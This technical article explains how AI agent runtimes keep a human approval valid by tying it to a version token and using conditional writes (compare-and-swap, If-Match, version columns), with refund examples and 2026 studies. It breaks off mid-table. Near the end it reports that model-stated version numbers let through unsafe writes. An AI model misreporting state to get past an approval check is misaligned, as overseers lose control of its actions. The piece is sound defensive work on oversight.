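# Running an approved agent action only if its target is unchanged: preconditions, version checks and compare-and-swap

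## How a conditional write protects an approved action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as changing a database record or issuing a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. A common safeguard is to have a person review a change the agent proposes and approve it before the software makes it. But the record can change during the review or shortly afterwards, and the approval then applies to a state of the record that no longer exists. A *conditional write* guards against this by including a test. The system that holds the record applies the write only if the test passes, and it performs the test and the write as one indivisible step.

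The *approver* is the person who allows or rejects the proposed action. The *runtime* is the software around the model that serves the agent's reads, holds proposals until the approver decides, and sends the writes. The *target* is the record, file or other resource that the action will change. A conditional write's *precondition* is the test that the write must pass. The simplest precondition compares *version tokens*, which are values that each identify one state of the target, such as a version number that goes up by one with every change.

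### One refund, two outcomes

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, illustrate the problem with a customer's refund. The agent reads version 11 of the order, which is recorded as delivered, defective, not yet refunded and worth 80 GBP. The agent may refund up to 100 GBP, so it proposes a refund of 80 GBP, and the approver allows it. Then another worker handling the same complaint refunds the order, which moves to version 12, and the agent's write runs a minute later.

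The outcome depends on the order system. We assume here that it pays the customer every time it accepts a refund write, and that each write replaces the refund entry on the order. The clock times below are illustrative.

| Time | Event | Write without a condition | Write that requires version 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent reads the order and proposes the refund | Version 11 | Version 11 |
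| 10:40 | Approver allows the refund | Version 11 | Version 11 |
| 10:41 | Another worker refunds the order | Version 12; customer has 80 GBP | Version 12; customer has 80 GBP |
| 10:42 | The agent's write arrives | Accepted: version 13; customer has 160 GBP | Refused: still version 12; customer has 80 GBP |

The refund was right when the approver allowed it, and the other worker was also entitled to issue one. It doesn't matter much that the other worker's refund came after the approval. If it had come at 10:20, before the approval but after the approver's screen was filled at 10:00, the agent's write would still have been applied to version 12 and done the same damage.

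The unconditional write causes two problems, which can occur separately. One is the *lost update*, in which a write silently replaces someone else's change because its sender was working from an older state. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) describes it as one client accidentally overwriting the work of another client acting in parallel. In the refund case, the other worker's entry disappears from the order, along with whatever reason that worker gave. This can also happen without an approver, such as when two clerks edit the same order.

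The other is the *stale approval*, an approval given for a state of the target that no longer holds. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give an example in which no write overwrites another. A team has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. While a transfer of 1 credit waits for a person's approval, a second transfer of 1 credit goes through from a different account. If the first transfer then runs because it was approved, the team will have spent 11 credits. A version check on the account would pass because the transfers touch different accounts, but the team would still exceed its limit. A version check on the record being written prevents lost updates to that record, but it stops a stale approval only if the record also contains the facts the approval relied on. In the refund case, the most important fact, "not yet refunded", is on the order,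 but the limit of 100 GBP may well be stored elsewhere.

Rechecking permissions before a write is no substitute for a conditional write. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out that an approval nobody has revoked can still be invalid for the target's current revision. It reports a test on a live agent runtime in which one approved write overwrote newer content. The runtime had rechecked the actor, path and permissions, but not the revision.

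A passed version check establishes only that the target has not changed since the agent read it. If the agent misread the complaint and the item was never defective, the refund is wrong at both 10:00 and 10:42, but the check still passes. It also passes if the approver clicked "allow" without reading. Lyu and colleagues note that their more elaborate check also gives no assurance that the agent picked the best action. A refusal does not prove that the refund is wrong, since correcting the spelling of the customer's name also moves the order to version 12.

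### Why not lock the order until the approver decides?

A lock lets one process deny others access to a piece of data. If the runtime locked the order at 10:00 and released it after the write, the other worker could not issue the second refund, and no change to the order could make the approval stale. Databases routinely use locks for operations that last milliseconds.

Locking the target until a person approves the action can block other processes for a long time, for example if that person is in a meeting. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, objected that locks sharply reduce concurrency when a process has to keep a busy piece of data locked while it waits for a disk access. Herlihy (1991), in *Wait-Free Synchronization*, made a related complaint about critical sections, which are stretches of code that only one process may be in at a time. If that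 process stalls, the others cannot progress.

Peng and Wu measured the effect with MasuGate, their research prototype for controlling agents' actions, which runs on a PostgreSQL database. In one experiment, a transfer waited for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competing for the same budget were attempted. With a single global lock held during the wait, none of the 16 committed before the approval came, and their 95th-percentile latency rose to about 1,081 milliseconds. In a larger run with one-second approvals and between 2 and 64 teams, the global lock blocked all unrelated work during that second at every team count, and a longer approval would block it for longer.

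The same experiments include a hold that is narrower than a lock on the whole system and covers only the budget in question. With this hold, all 16 unrelated transfers went through during the wait, and only the competitor had to queue, for about a second. A lock on one order is therefore feasible, and it has the advantage of keeping the approval valid. When the prototype took no hold and rechecked at the end, the competitor got in first, and every pending approval in the larger run lost its basis. But that workload was designed to include competitors for the same budgets. Where conflicts are rare, a hold makes people wait for protection they seldom need, and on the refunded order those people would include the customer trying to correct an address.

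Keeping a database transaction open has further problems. A transaction usually lasts only as long as its connection, so a restart of the runtime at 10:30 would drop the lock without the approver knowing. Peng and Wu add that many external services cannot take part in a database transaction, and that holding one open across network calls is often undesirable. Lyu and colleagues call the approach "neither practical nor sufficient" for agents, which may propose an action after drawing on several databases, services and documents that no single transaction covers.

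### Compare-and-swap

The alternative is to leave the order unlocked, let everyone carry on, and test at the last moment whether anything has happened. The basic operation for this is *compare-and-swap*, which replaces a value only if it still equals an expected value. In the form that Herlihy gives, with the names changed slightly:

```
compare_and_swap(target, expected, new):   # one indivisible step
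    current = target.value
    if current == expected:
        target.value = new
    return current
```

Compare-and-swap returns the value it found in the target. If that value equals the expected one, the swap took place. Otherwise, the operation leaves the target unchanged, and the caller has its current value. For anything larger than a single number, systems generally compare a version token instead of the whole content, and store a new token with the new content. The agent's write specifies version 11, but the target is now at version 12, so the write changes nothing.

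The protection depends on the comment in the first line. Suppose the runtime reads the version itself just before 10:42, finds 11, and then sends an ordinary write. This is *check-then-write*, and it leaves a gap between the read and the write. If the other worker's refund lands in that gap, even a few milliseconds after the read, the runtime still pays twice. Reading again just before the write shortens the gap but doesn't close it. The data store has to compare the version and make the change in a single step.

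Compare-and-swap was already a standard processor operation when Herlihy showed how much stronger it is than plain reads and writes. He gave each kind of shared object a *consensus number*, the largest number of processes that can use the object, along with ordinary read/write memory, to agree on one value, with each process finishing in a finite number of its own steps however slow the others are. Plain read/write memory has consensus number 1, so it cannot guarantee this even for two processes. A queue has consensus number 2, and compare-and-swap works for any number of processes.

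The proof for compare-and-swap is short. A shared register starts out empty, and every process tries to replace "empty" with its own proposal. Exactly one succeeds. All the others get the winner's proposal back as the current value, so everyone knows the result. In the refund case "version 11" plays the part of "empty": any number of workers may hold a write that expects version 11, and only the first to arrive can move the order on. (Programs can build locks out of plain reads and writes, but then a stalled lock-holder blocks the rest, which is the problem from before.)

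Lyu and colleagues tested this race 7,000 times. In each run, two independent connections to a SQLite database waited at a barrier and then issued the same update, conditional on the same version. Exactly one update committed every time. The test ran on a single machine, so it supports the pattern but doesn't show how a distributed database behaves.

### The two everyday forms

Few people who build agent runtimes will call compare-and-swap by that name. They will meet it in web interfaces and in SQL.

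On the web, a server can label the current state of a resource with an *ETag*, a short string that it sends along with the content. A client that wants to change the resource returns the string in a header, If-Match. For the refund:

```
GET /orders/4711
  reply:  200 OK
          ETag: "11"

PUT /orders/4711
If-Match: "11"
  reply:  412 Precondition Failed
```

A 412 reply means that the condition was false, here because the other worker's refund has changed the ETag to "12". The web page *412 precondition failed* shows the same pattern for an article that several people edit. Fielding and Reschke define the tag as opaque, so the server may use a revision number or a hash of the content, and the client only has to return what it received. RFC 9110, which replaced their 2014 text, requires the server to evaluate If-Match before performing the request. However, Thomson (2025), answering a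 question on the HTTP working group's mailing list, agreed that this requirement binds only servers that choose to handle If-Match.

In a database the usual device is a column that holds the version number:

```
UPDATE orders
SET    refund_gbp = 80, version = version + 1
WHERE  id = 4711 AND version = 11;
```

The database finds and changes the row in one statement, then reports how many rows it changed. A count of one means the refund was recorded on the order, and zero means no order 4711 at version 11 exists any more. The runtime has to check the count because a statement that matches no rows doesn't cause an error. Every other program that changes orders also has to raise the version. If the other worker's software doesn't, the order is still at version 11 after the first refund, and the agent's write succeeds.

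### From database transactions to approvals

These devices are forms of *optimistic concurrency control*, a general method that Kung and Robinson worked out. Work proceeds without locks, and the system checks for conflicting changes just before the result takes effect. The optimism is the hope that conflicts will be rare. In their simplest example, two processes work at the same rate, and each picks one of *n* records at random for every transaction. A lock is then needed, on average, at most once in *n* transactions. For a more realistic case, insertions into a large tree-shaped database index, they estimated that the chance of one insertion forcing a concurrent one to restart was below 0.0007.

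Optimistic concurrency control divides a transaction into three phases. In the *read phase*, the transaction reads freely and makes its changes on private copies that no other transaction can see. In the *validation phase*, the system checks whether any transaction that has committed since this one began wrote something that this one had read. If so, the transaction starts again from the beginning. If not, the *write phase* makes the private copies public. In the simplest version, validation and the write phase share one critical section, so no other transaction can write between them. A version column provides a simpler form of this check for a transaction that has read a single record. If the version number has changed since the read, another transaction has written to that record.

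The refund also has three stages, propose, approve and execute, but they don't match the transaction's three phases in order. Approval belongs to the read phase, as its last and by far its longest part, because the approver is looking at what the agent read at 10:00, whereas validation compares the transaction with what has happened *since* it read. The proposed refund, held by the runtime and hidden from everyone else's software, corresponds to the private copy. Validation and writing both belong to the execute stage, where they have to happen together. A runtime that treats the approver's yes as validation has skipped validation, and produces the outcome in the third column of the table.

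An approval takes minutes or days, which strains the original assumptions. Kung and Robinson did expect the read phase of an index insertion to last orders of magnitude longer than the other two phases, because it waits for the disk. If other people and programs change an order once a day on average, at random moments, the chance of a change is about 1 in 86,000 during a one-second wait, 0.7% during ten minutes and 86% over two days. Real records don't change at such an even rate, and the risk depends on more than elapsed time. *Approved Too Late* (2026), a study of automated judges in five simulated systems, found that the same delay changed between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts, depending partly on how each system behaved. The study didn't include human approvers, so its percentages don't apply to them, but there is little reason to expect one waiting time to be safe for every kind of record.

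A long pause also makes one of Kung and Robinson's remedies unworkable. For a transaction that repeatedly fails validation, they proposed rerunning it while keeping all others out, which they note is equivalent to write-locking the entire database. If the rerun has to wait for approval, the database stays locked until a person decides.

Agent approval also differs from a database transaction because it relies on a person's judgement. When a transaction fails validation, the same program runs again on fresh data, so its new result is as good as the old one would have been. Software cannot rerun an approver's judgement, which depends on the current state as much as on the proposal. For example, *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for operations on agents' stored memories, shows the reviewer a structured comparison of the proposed write with the current state. If that state changes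 after approval, the comparison changes too, even if the proposed write is identical, and the reviewer has not approved the new comparison.

Several recent designs therefore tie the approval itself to a version. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), which deals with coding agents, an approval is a single-use receipt that names the actor, action, target and version, among other things. The receipt lapses when the latest version of the code changes, even if the branch name and pull request look the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties the approval to the task state and the revision behind it, and a change in either invalidates the approval.

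A receipt like this records which version the approver approved, but it does not by itself prevent the target from changing between the check and the write. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* distinguishes the two problems, since a runtime can compare revisions, find them equal, and still overwrite a change made just before its own write. The runtime therefore has to send the receipt's version with the write, and the target has to compare it with its current version.

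## Choosing what must stay unchanged

Requiring version 11 prevents the double refund, but it also stops some refunds that are still right. If someone corrects the spelling of the customer's name, for example, the order system refuses the agent's write. This is a *false refusal*, a refusal caused by a change that doesn't affect whether the action is right. The customer waits, and the approver has to review the same refund again. A narrower precondition would avoid this, but it would also let the refund go through despite more changes, some of which will matter.

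### From the whole system to single facts

A precondition can cover anything from the whole system down to a few facts. For the refund, the main options look like this:

```
anything in the system    change_counter = 90210

the whole order           order.version = 11

selected fields           order.delivered = true
                          order.defective = true
                          order.refunded  = false
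                          order.amount    = 80
                          refund_limit    = 100

facts                     order.delivered and order.defective
                          and not order.refunded
                          and 80 <= refund_limit
```

The broadest option is a *global check*, which compares a counter that goes up with every change anywhere in the system. It catches both a lowered refund limit and a second refund, provided every change raises the counter. But it also refuses the refund when someone edits a different customer's order.

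A *version check* on the order catches every change to that record, including changes nobody anticipated. But it misses anything stored elsewhere, and it causes the false refusal over the customer's name.

If the order system compares only the fields the agent relied on, a spelling change elsewhere doesn't block the refund. But if the limit falls from 100 GBP to 90 GBP, the comparison fails, even though a refund of 80 GBP is still allowed.

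A *fact check* tests whether the facts that justify the action still hold, regardless of the version token. It allows the refund if the limit is 90 GBP and refuses it if the limit is 50 GBP. However, it detects only the problems that someone has written it to test for.

D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a formula for the cost of a broad check. They study commands to factory machines, which can also go out of date between decision and execution. If updates arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a time Δ passes between reading a version and comparing it, the chance of refusing a command that is still valid is

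```
1 − e^(−λΔ)
```

Here λ counts only the updates that change the version being compared. The same arithmetic works for an approval, with Δ as the 42 minutes between the agent's read and its write. If the shop's whole system makes 10,000 changes a day, about 290 of them fall within those 42 minutes, so a global check is practically certain to refuse. If the order changes once a day on average, and nearly all of those changes are harmless, a version check on the order falsely refuses about 2.9% of the time.

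In their own experiments, only milliseconds passed between the two readings, yet a global check refused 12% of valid commands when unrelated updates arrived 20 times a second, and 64% at 100 times a second. Checks on the relevant fields refused none. Field checks did worse in a test with recorded pressure readings from a hydraulic rig. The command required the pressure to stay below a threshold, which it always did, but the exact reading changed almost every time. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, the field check refused 37% of valid commands, as many as the global check. A check that reacted only when the pressure crossed the threshold refused none.

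### Five changes to one refund

Lyu and colleagues consider five changes that could happen after the agent proposes the 80 GBP refund. The table compares three of the checks on those changes. Its results hold if the refund limit is stored in a separate record from the order and both the field check and the fact check include it. The last column gives the outcome in ATR, the prototype runtime they built.

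| Change | Is the refund still right? | Whole order | Selected fields | Facts | ATR outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name changes | Yes | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | REFRESH |
| Limit falls to 90 GBP | Yes | Accepted | Refused | Accepted | KEEP |
| Limit falls to 50 GBP | No | Accepted | Refused | Refused | BLOCK |
| Defect flag corrected to "not defective" | No | Refused | Refused | Refused | REPLAN |
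| Another worker refunds the order | No | Refused | Refused | Refused | BLOCK |

A global check would refuse in all five cases. The version check on the order wrongly refuses when the name changes and wrongly accepts a refund above the new limit. Adding the version of the limit record would catch the fall to 50 GBP, but would also cause a false refusal at 90 GBP. The fact check gets all five right, but only because its list happens to contain every fact that these changes affect. It also needs an extra mechanism to test the order and the limit in one step when they are separate records.

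A plain conditional write either goes through or fails. ATR has two outcomes on each side:

- **KEEP** leaves the proposal as it is, because no recorded condition has become false.
- **REFRESH** also lets the proposal stand, but an explicit rule updates details that played no part in the decision, such as the customer's name.
- **REPLAN** means that the proposed action is no longer justified, although the task may still be possible. If the item turns out not to be defective, the customer's complaint still needs an answer.
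- **BLOCK** stops the write because a condition concerning safety, authority, policy or an irreversible effect is false, missing, contradictory or impossible to verify.

Developers decide in advance whether a given condition leads to REPLAN or BLOCK when it fails. If a change affects several conditions, the most severe result applies. This distinction is useful even without the rest of ATR, because an agent that is told only "refused" can't tell whether to look for another solution or stop.

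### How ATR finds the affected conditions

Developers write each condition as a test that software can run. The refund has five conditions: the order was delivered, the item is defective, nobody has refunded it, 80 GBP is within the current limit, and the agent has authority to issue refunds. The agent's free-text reasoning isn't a condition, although a person may want to read it later.

For every pending action, ATR links what the agent read to the decision it reached, the action it proposed and the operation that will carry the action out. It stores the version of each item read and attaches the conditions to the decision. A reverse index leads from each item back to the decisions that used it. When the limit falls to 50 GBP, ATR works as follows:

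1. It looks up the limit in the index and finds the decision that this customer qualifies for a refund.
2. It follows the links from that decision to the actions still pending, here the 80 GBP refund.
3. It reads the current values and reruns the affected condition. Since 80 is more than 50, the condition fails.
4. It takes the most severe result, which is BLOCK, and does not send the write.

If the limit had fallen only to 90 GBP, ATR would have sent a conditional write with the version tokens of the values it had just checked. If the target changes again before the write, the write fails and ATR repeats the check. Change notifications serve only as an early warning. ATR rereads the required data and compares the versions just before any write, so a lost notification does no harm.

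Lyu and colleagues tested ATR on refunds, repairs to cloud services and purchasing, with five changes in each. They ran these 15 distinct cases 210,000 times in total, and ATR gave the expected outcome every time. A runtime with no check released all 126,000 actions that a change had invalidated. A runtime that replanned after every version change released none of these, but it replanned all 84,000 actions that were still valid.

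The 210,000 runs show that the program applies its rules properly, but not that anyone could write the right rules for a real business, because the developers wrote the rules and used those same rules to determine which outcome counted as correct. No language model took part in the runs.

Tracing does save work. In a smaller test where the program saved its state and resumed later, ATR reran an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with 6.0 for a version that rechecked everything. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took 9.3 microseconds and the full recheck took about 2.6 milliseconds. The difference could matter in a runtime with thousands of pending actions and constant changes. For a single refund that has already waited 42 minutes, rerunning all five conditions before the write is simpler and fast enough.

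### False refusals on a real database

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares a global check, a version check and a fact check on a PostgreSQL database. Its test suite, ShiftGuard, contains sixteen operations an agent might perform on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone a role.

The suite pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. In one example, the agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. A harmful change marks the validation as failed, and a harmless one updates an audit field. Both move the record from version 17 to version 18, so a version check can't distinguish them. Another harmless change writes a note to a separate table and leaves the snapshot at version 17.

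In the main experiment, a second program made its change at the worst possible moment, immediately before the agent's write. Each check faced 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 trials with no change at all. An unconditional write went ahead after every harmful change. None of the three checks let one through, but they differed widely on the harmless changes:

| Check | Harmless changes refused | Safe completions, as a share of all trials |
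|---|---|---|
| Global check | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 80% | 38.1% |
| Fact check | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% follows from the set-up, because 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes touched the target record and a version check refuses the action after any such change.

No check could complete every trial safely, because a correct refusal often leaves the job undone. In about 700 of the harmful trials, the record still ended in a valid final state. The scoring counts these trials as completed for all three checks, even when the other program did the work. Of the 1,920 trials that were not harmful, the fact check completed all, the version check 640 and the global check 320.

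Zheng and colleagues fixed the mix of harmful and harmless changes by design, so the version check's 80% refusal rate for harmless changes is not an estimate for production. In another of their experiments, sixteen programs changed records at random times while agents paused for 0.3 seconds before writing. The version check's false refusals rose from 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless to 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, the fact check safely completed 77.8% of attempts, compared with 33.5% for the version check and 3.5% for the global check.

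The ranking also held in a replay of 3,456 proposals from three small language models, provided that the runtime rather than the model supplied the version number. The checks differed little in speed. In the main experiment, the median time was 0.10 milliseconds for the version check and 0.19 milliseconds for the fact check.

The same trade-off arises when permissions change instead of records. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) reports that a version check on proposals, made after the agent had reread the current policy, blocked wrong actions but could also withhold authorised ones. Anyone who measures only the wrong actions will miss the authorised ones that were withheld.

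### When a fact is missing from the list

The fact check's good results apply only to the conditions its developers had declared. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards outside those conditions, with 20 trials of each:

- The approval for granting a role expired.
- Someone promoted a newer snapshot.
- Another program began replacing the same credential.
- A job began using a file that the agent was about to delete.
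- The quota for extra workers ran out.

The fact check allowed the write in every trial. The version check stopped the writes affected by the expired approval, the newer snapshot and the credential replacement, because each of those changes altered the target record. No check caught the new use of the file or the exhausted quota, which were recorded in other tables. Even the global check missed them, because changes to those tables didn't raise its counter.

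The main reason to put up with a version check's false refusals is that it also catches changes nobody foresaw. It stops the role from being granted after an approval expires, even if nobody considered that approvals might expire. On an order, the unforeseen change might be a fraud warning or a note that the customer has accepted a replacement instead. A version check blocks the refund after either change, while a fact check with the four conditions in the example allows it.

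Leaving out a known condition has a similar effect. When Zheng and colleagues removed the policy condition, the fact check let through 20% of the harmful changes. Without the condition that the action hadn't already taken place, it let through 10%. Removing the record-integrity condition made no difference, because another condition happened to catch the same cases. Testing a condition on the wrong record of the same kind let through 36.2% of the harmful changes, more than any omission did.

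Lyu and colleagues measured omissions differently, by randomly removing the only link between a changed item and the decision it should have invalidated. They ran 35,000 harmful trials at each omission rate. ATR wrongly allowed 0.95% of the harmful actions with 1% of the links missing, 5.05% with 5% missing, and 9.97% with 10% missing. Nearly every omission led to a wrong action because no other link could trigger the recheck.

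A missing link is easier to guard against than a missing condition, because adding links can't supply a condition that nobody wrote. If developers are unsure which data influenced a decision, ATR can link the decision to everything the agent was given, though this causes some unnecessary rechecks.

It is therefore risky to let the agent decide which conditions to list. D'Agati and colleagues tested a command to restart a conveyor whose sender had left out the condition that the production line must be running. The command went out every time, even though an operator had paused the line. Once the operator made that condition compulsory for all restart commands, none went out. For refunds, the shop could likewise attach "not yet refunded" and "within the limit" to every proposal, whether or not the agent mentions them. Lyu and colleagues also want developers to treat any condition from a model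 as untrusted until they have tied it to a test that software can run.

*Matoi* (Wang, 2026), a preprint without peer review, gives another refund example that helps in drawing up such a list. A support agent is to refund 73 US dollars and notify an internal helpdesk. A new colour theme on the dashboard affects neither step, but a new destination for the notification changes what the action does. If the refund ceiling falls from 80 dollars to 40, the action would still do the same thing, but the agent no longer has permission for it. Replacing the software that carries out the refund may leave the amount and destination unchanged, yet the original permission may cover only the old software. A list that describes only the order and the complaint would miss both the lower ceiling and the new software.

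### Approvers who mean "exactly this state"

Even a complete list may not match what the approver intended. Someone who clicks "allow" may mean only "refund this order as I see it here", which a version check enforces, or more broadly "refund it as long as it is still defective, unrefunded and within the limit", which a check of those facts enforces.

The narrower reading is clearly right for some work, such as code review. A reviewer reads the code as a whole, and any line may have influenced the decision, so there is no short list of facts to recheck. *Loop Engineering* accordingly does not treat approval for one version of a plan as approval for the next, or permission to use a test environment as permission to use the live one.

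*Beyond Approved Actions* applies strict checks to more than the target record. If the application approves payment of an invoice and somebody then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses, even though the invoice is unchanged. A version check on the invoice alone would not detect the vendor's change in status.

*VirtualSet* (2026), a system for actions on linked business data, takes a middle position. An approval remains valid after an edit if the sources, observations, target state and permission recorded with it are unchanged. If one of those sources changes, the approval lapses, even if the new source supplies identical values. A fact check would accept the new source because it compares only the values.

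Fact checks also miss changes that someone has undone. Suppose another worker refunds the order at 10:41 and cancels the refund 30 seconds later. At 10:42, "not yet refunded" is true again, so a fact check allows the agent's write. A version check blocks it because the version number has risen twice. The approver would probably want to know why a colleague issued a refund and then cancelled it.

D'Agati and colleagues tested this with a production line that an operator paused and then restarted while a command was waiting. Checking only the conditions released the command in all 250 trials. Checks that also compared versions released it in none and still passed all 125 valid commands in a control test.

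One of those checks combines the advantages of both approaches by giving each condition its own version number, which goes up only when the condition changes from true to false or back. Other changes to the underlying values don't raise the number, but a refund that is issued and then reversed does. An order system could similarly keep a counter that goes up whenever an order becomes refunded or stops being refunded. Tracking conditions this way adds work to every update. With 10,000 registered conditions, the prototype's main storage layout handled only about five updates a second.

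After a name change, ATR reruns the affected conditions and sends a write that requires version 12. This is technically sound, but the approver saw only version 11, so the approval covers the write only if the approver agreed to the conditions as well as the refund.

The approval screen can state which conditions must still hold: "Refund 80 GBP, provided that the item is still recorded as delivered, defective and not refunded, and the limit is at least 80 GBP." An approver who relied on something else, such as a note about the customer's earlier complaints, can see that the list omits it. If the screen shows only the order and an "allow" button, the runtime should assume that the approval applies to the order as shown.

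### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action and whether someone can list every fact that would change the decision.

| | The deciding facts can all be listed | Some deciding facts can't be listed |
|---|---|---|
| **The action can be undone** | Fact check | Version check on the fields the approver saw |
| **The action can't be undone** | Fact check, plus a version check on the fields behind those facts | Version check on the whole record, plus fact checks on anything relevant outside it |

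An action should count as undone only if its consequences are undone too. A runtime can restore a deleted line in a customer's file, but it can't recall an email sent because of the deletion.

Rough numbers help in borderline cases. Suppose a second look by the approver costs 2 GBP and a wrong refund costs 80 GBP. After a 42-minute wait, the version check causes false refusals about 2.9% of the time, which costs about 6 pence per refund. Dropping the version check is worthwhile only if the fact check alone would let through fewer than about 1 wrong refund in 1,400. If the shop could reverse a wrong refund for 5 GBP, that threshold would be 1 in 87. If approvals took two days, the version check would refuse 86% of the time, and the threshold at 80 GBP per mistake would be 1 in 46. Relying on the fact check alone therefore makes more sense the longer approvals take, the more often records change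 and the less a mistake costs.

The rule doesn't suit actions whose purpose is to stop something. D'Agati and colleagues let a stop command through without rechecking its conditions, because refusing it would leave the machine running. Similarly, when an agent proposes to disable a stolen account, a recent change to the account holder's phone number is no reason to leave the account open.

The refund belongs in the bottom right of the table. The shop may not get its money back, and orders contain free-text notes that no list of facts will cover. The write should therefore go through only if the order is still at version 11 and the refund limit is at least 80 GBP. Correcting a name will then sometimes send the refund back to the approver, but lowering the limit to 90 GBP won't.

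## Recording the version the approver saw

Requiring version 11 protects the approver's decision only if version 11 was on the approver's screen. The order system can't verify that, because it only compares the token it receives with the order's current one. The runtime therefore has to link the token to the screen when it prepares the screen.

### From the read to the write

The procedure has four steps:

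1. Fetch the order and its version token in one response.
2. Draw the approval screen from that response.
3. When the approver allows the action, store the token with the approval.
4. Send that same token with the write.

For the refund, it looks like this:

```
10:00  GET /orders/4711
         reply:  ETag: "11"
                 {"delivered": true, "defective": true,
                  "refunded": false, "amount_gbp": 80}

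10:00  runtime draws the screen from this reply
       and keeps "11" with the proposal

10:40  approver allows the refund
         approval record:  action   refund 80 GBP
                           target   /orders/4711
                           version  "11"

10:42  PUT /orders/4711
       If-Match: "11"
```

The other worker's refund at 10:41 has moved the order to version 12, so the order system refuses the write.

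Step 1 requires a single response because someone can change the order between two requests. In SQL, the runtime should select the version column in the same statement as the other fields.

The agent and the approver should work from the same response. If the agent read version 11 of an order, but the runtime reads the order again for the approval screen and gets version 12, the agent's proposal is based on a version the approver doesn't see. In that case, the runtime should let the agent reconsider its proposal before asking a person to decide.

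The approver may not open the request until 10:35, when the response is 35 minutes old. The runtime can fetch the order again and redraw the screen, as long as it replaces the content and the token together and the proposal still makes sense. If the screen updates itself, the approver's click should submit the token for the content displayed at that moment, for example in a hidden form field. If the server instead attaches the latest version it has when the click arrives, the approver may approve a change that the screen never showed.

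### A validity test for the approval record

*Loop Engineering* gives an exact test for whether an approval still counts. Its approval record, the single-use receipt described earlier, has seven fields: actor, action, target, version, scope, time of issue and whether someone has already used it. With the notation slightly simplified, a record *r* is valid in the current state *G* only if all six of these conditions hold:

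```
valid(r, G) =  trusted(r.actor)
          and  r.target = target(G)
          and  r.version = H(G)
          and  allowed(r.action, r.scope)
          and  not r.consumed
          and  fresh(r, G)
```

`H(G)` is the exact current version, which for code means the latest commit. The `fresh` condition covers expiry dates and any other event that cancels an approval of that kind. For the refund, `r.version` is 11 and `H(G)` is 12 by 10:42, so the approval is invalid even if the other five conditions hold, and nobody has to judge whether version 12 is close enough to version 11.

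MewDesign, a company that uses coding agents to develop its design product, had a case in which a review led to a new commit after a person had approved the previous one and the company had tested it. The workflow discarded the approval and the test evidence. About an hour later, it also rejected automated test results from the earlier state. The company's own staff reported this single case, so it shows that tying approvals and test results to a specific version can work in practice, but not how reliably.

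The runtime must also use the version in the record as the precondition of the write. *Loop Engineering* acknowledges that its implementation leaves a gap between checking the state and writing, so the state can change after the record has passed all six conditions but before the write.

### Fetching a fresh token just before the write

The commonest error is to leave the token out of the approval and fetch one when the write is due:

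```
10:42  HEAD /orders/4711
         reply:  ETag: "12"

10:42  PUT /orders/4711
       If-Match: "12"
         reply:  200 OK
```

A HEAD request returns a resource's headers without its content. Here it returns the tag of version 12, which already includes the other worker's refund. The order is still at version 12 when the write arrives, so the check passes and the customer receives 160 GBP. The approver never saw version 12, and the runtime didn't fetch its content in this exchange.

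The write is still conditional, but it now guards only against changes in the few milliseconds between the two requests, not in the 42 minutes before them. The error is hard to notice because the logs show a proper conditional write and very few refusals. It often comes from a general-purpose helper function that fetches a record, changes it and writes it back. Such a function works well for a program that makes its decision after the fetch, but here the approver made the decision at 10:40, before the fetch.

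A specification can also lead developers to make this mistake. Jurkovikj (2026), in *HTTP Profile for Synchronized Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)*, proposed rules for agents and other programs that update shared web resources. The first step of its "safe write protocol" was to get the current tag with a GET or HEAD request, so a developer who followed the steps at 10:42 would have sent version 12. The July revision, *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (2026), avoids this by requiring a client to hold the tag of the state on which it based the change. The client can write without fetching the resource again, but if the write fails, it must not simply swap in the newer tag and try again.

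The runtime may use a newer token only if the approver agreed to a list of conditions and the runtime has retested them. It must take that token from the same response as the facts it tested.

### A screen and a token from different copies

The second error can occur even if the runtime fetches everything before the approver decides. Many systems spread reads across replicas, which are copies of the main database. Changes reach the replicas after a delay, usually a short one.

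Suppose the other worker refunds the order just before the runtime prepares the approval screen. The main database now has version 12 of the order, but the replica still has version 11. The runtime fills in the screen from the replica and takes the version token from the main database. The approver sees an order that hasn't been refunded and approves the refund. The runtime then sends a write that requires version 12, the check passes, and the customer is refunded twice.

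With the main database at version 12, there are four possible combinations:

| Screen shows | Stored token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 11 | 11 | Refused; the approver has to look again |
| Version 11 | 12 | Accepted; the customer gets a second refund |
| Version 12 | 11 | Refused, whatever the approver decided |
| Version 12 | 12 | The approver sees the first refund and can reject the second |

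A lagging copy is therefore safe to use if the token comes from the same copy, because the worst outcome is a refusal. Pairing old content with a new token is dangerous, and a runtime can do this even without a replica. For instance, it might fill the approver's screen from a cache or a search index but get the token from the order system's API.

Storing the version as a column of the order prevents most of these mismatches, because the replica receives the column along with the rest of the row. The runtime only has to read the version and the order details from the same place. If the screen combines several records, such as the order and the refund limit, each record needs its own token or condition.

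### Keeping the token out of the model's hands

A runtime could let the model supply the token by having it include the order's version number in its proposal, which the runtime would then pass on. Zheng and colleagues tested this in their replay of proposals from three language models. A check that used the version the model stated let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, while a check that used the version the runtime had recorded when it served the read let through none.

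Nearly all the difference came from particular models. The researchers also collected a second set of proposals on other hardware and added three more models. The table gives the share of decisions that led to an unsafe write when the check used the model's stated version:

| Model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
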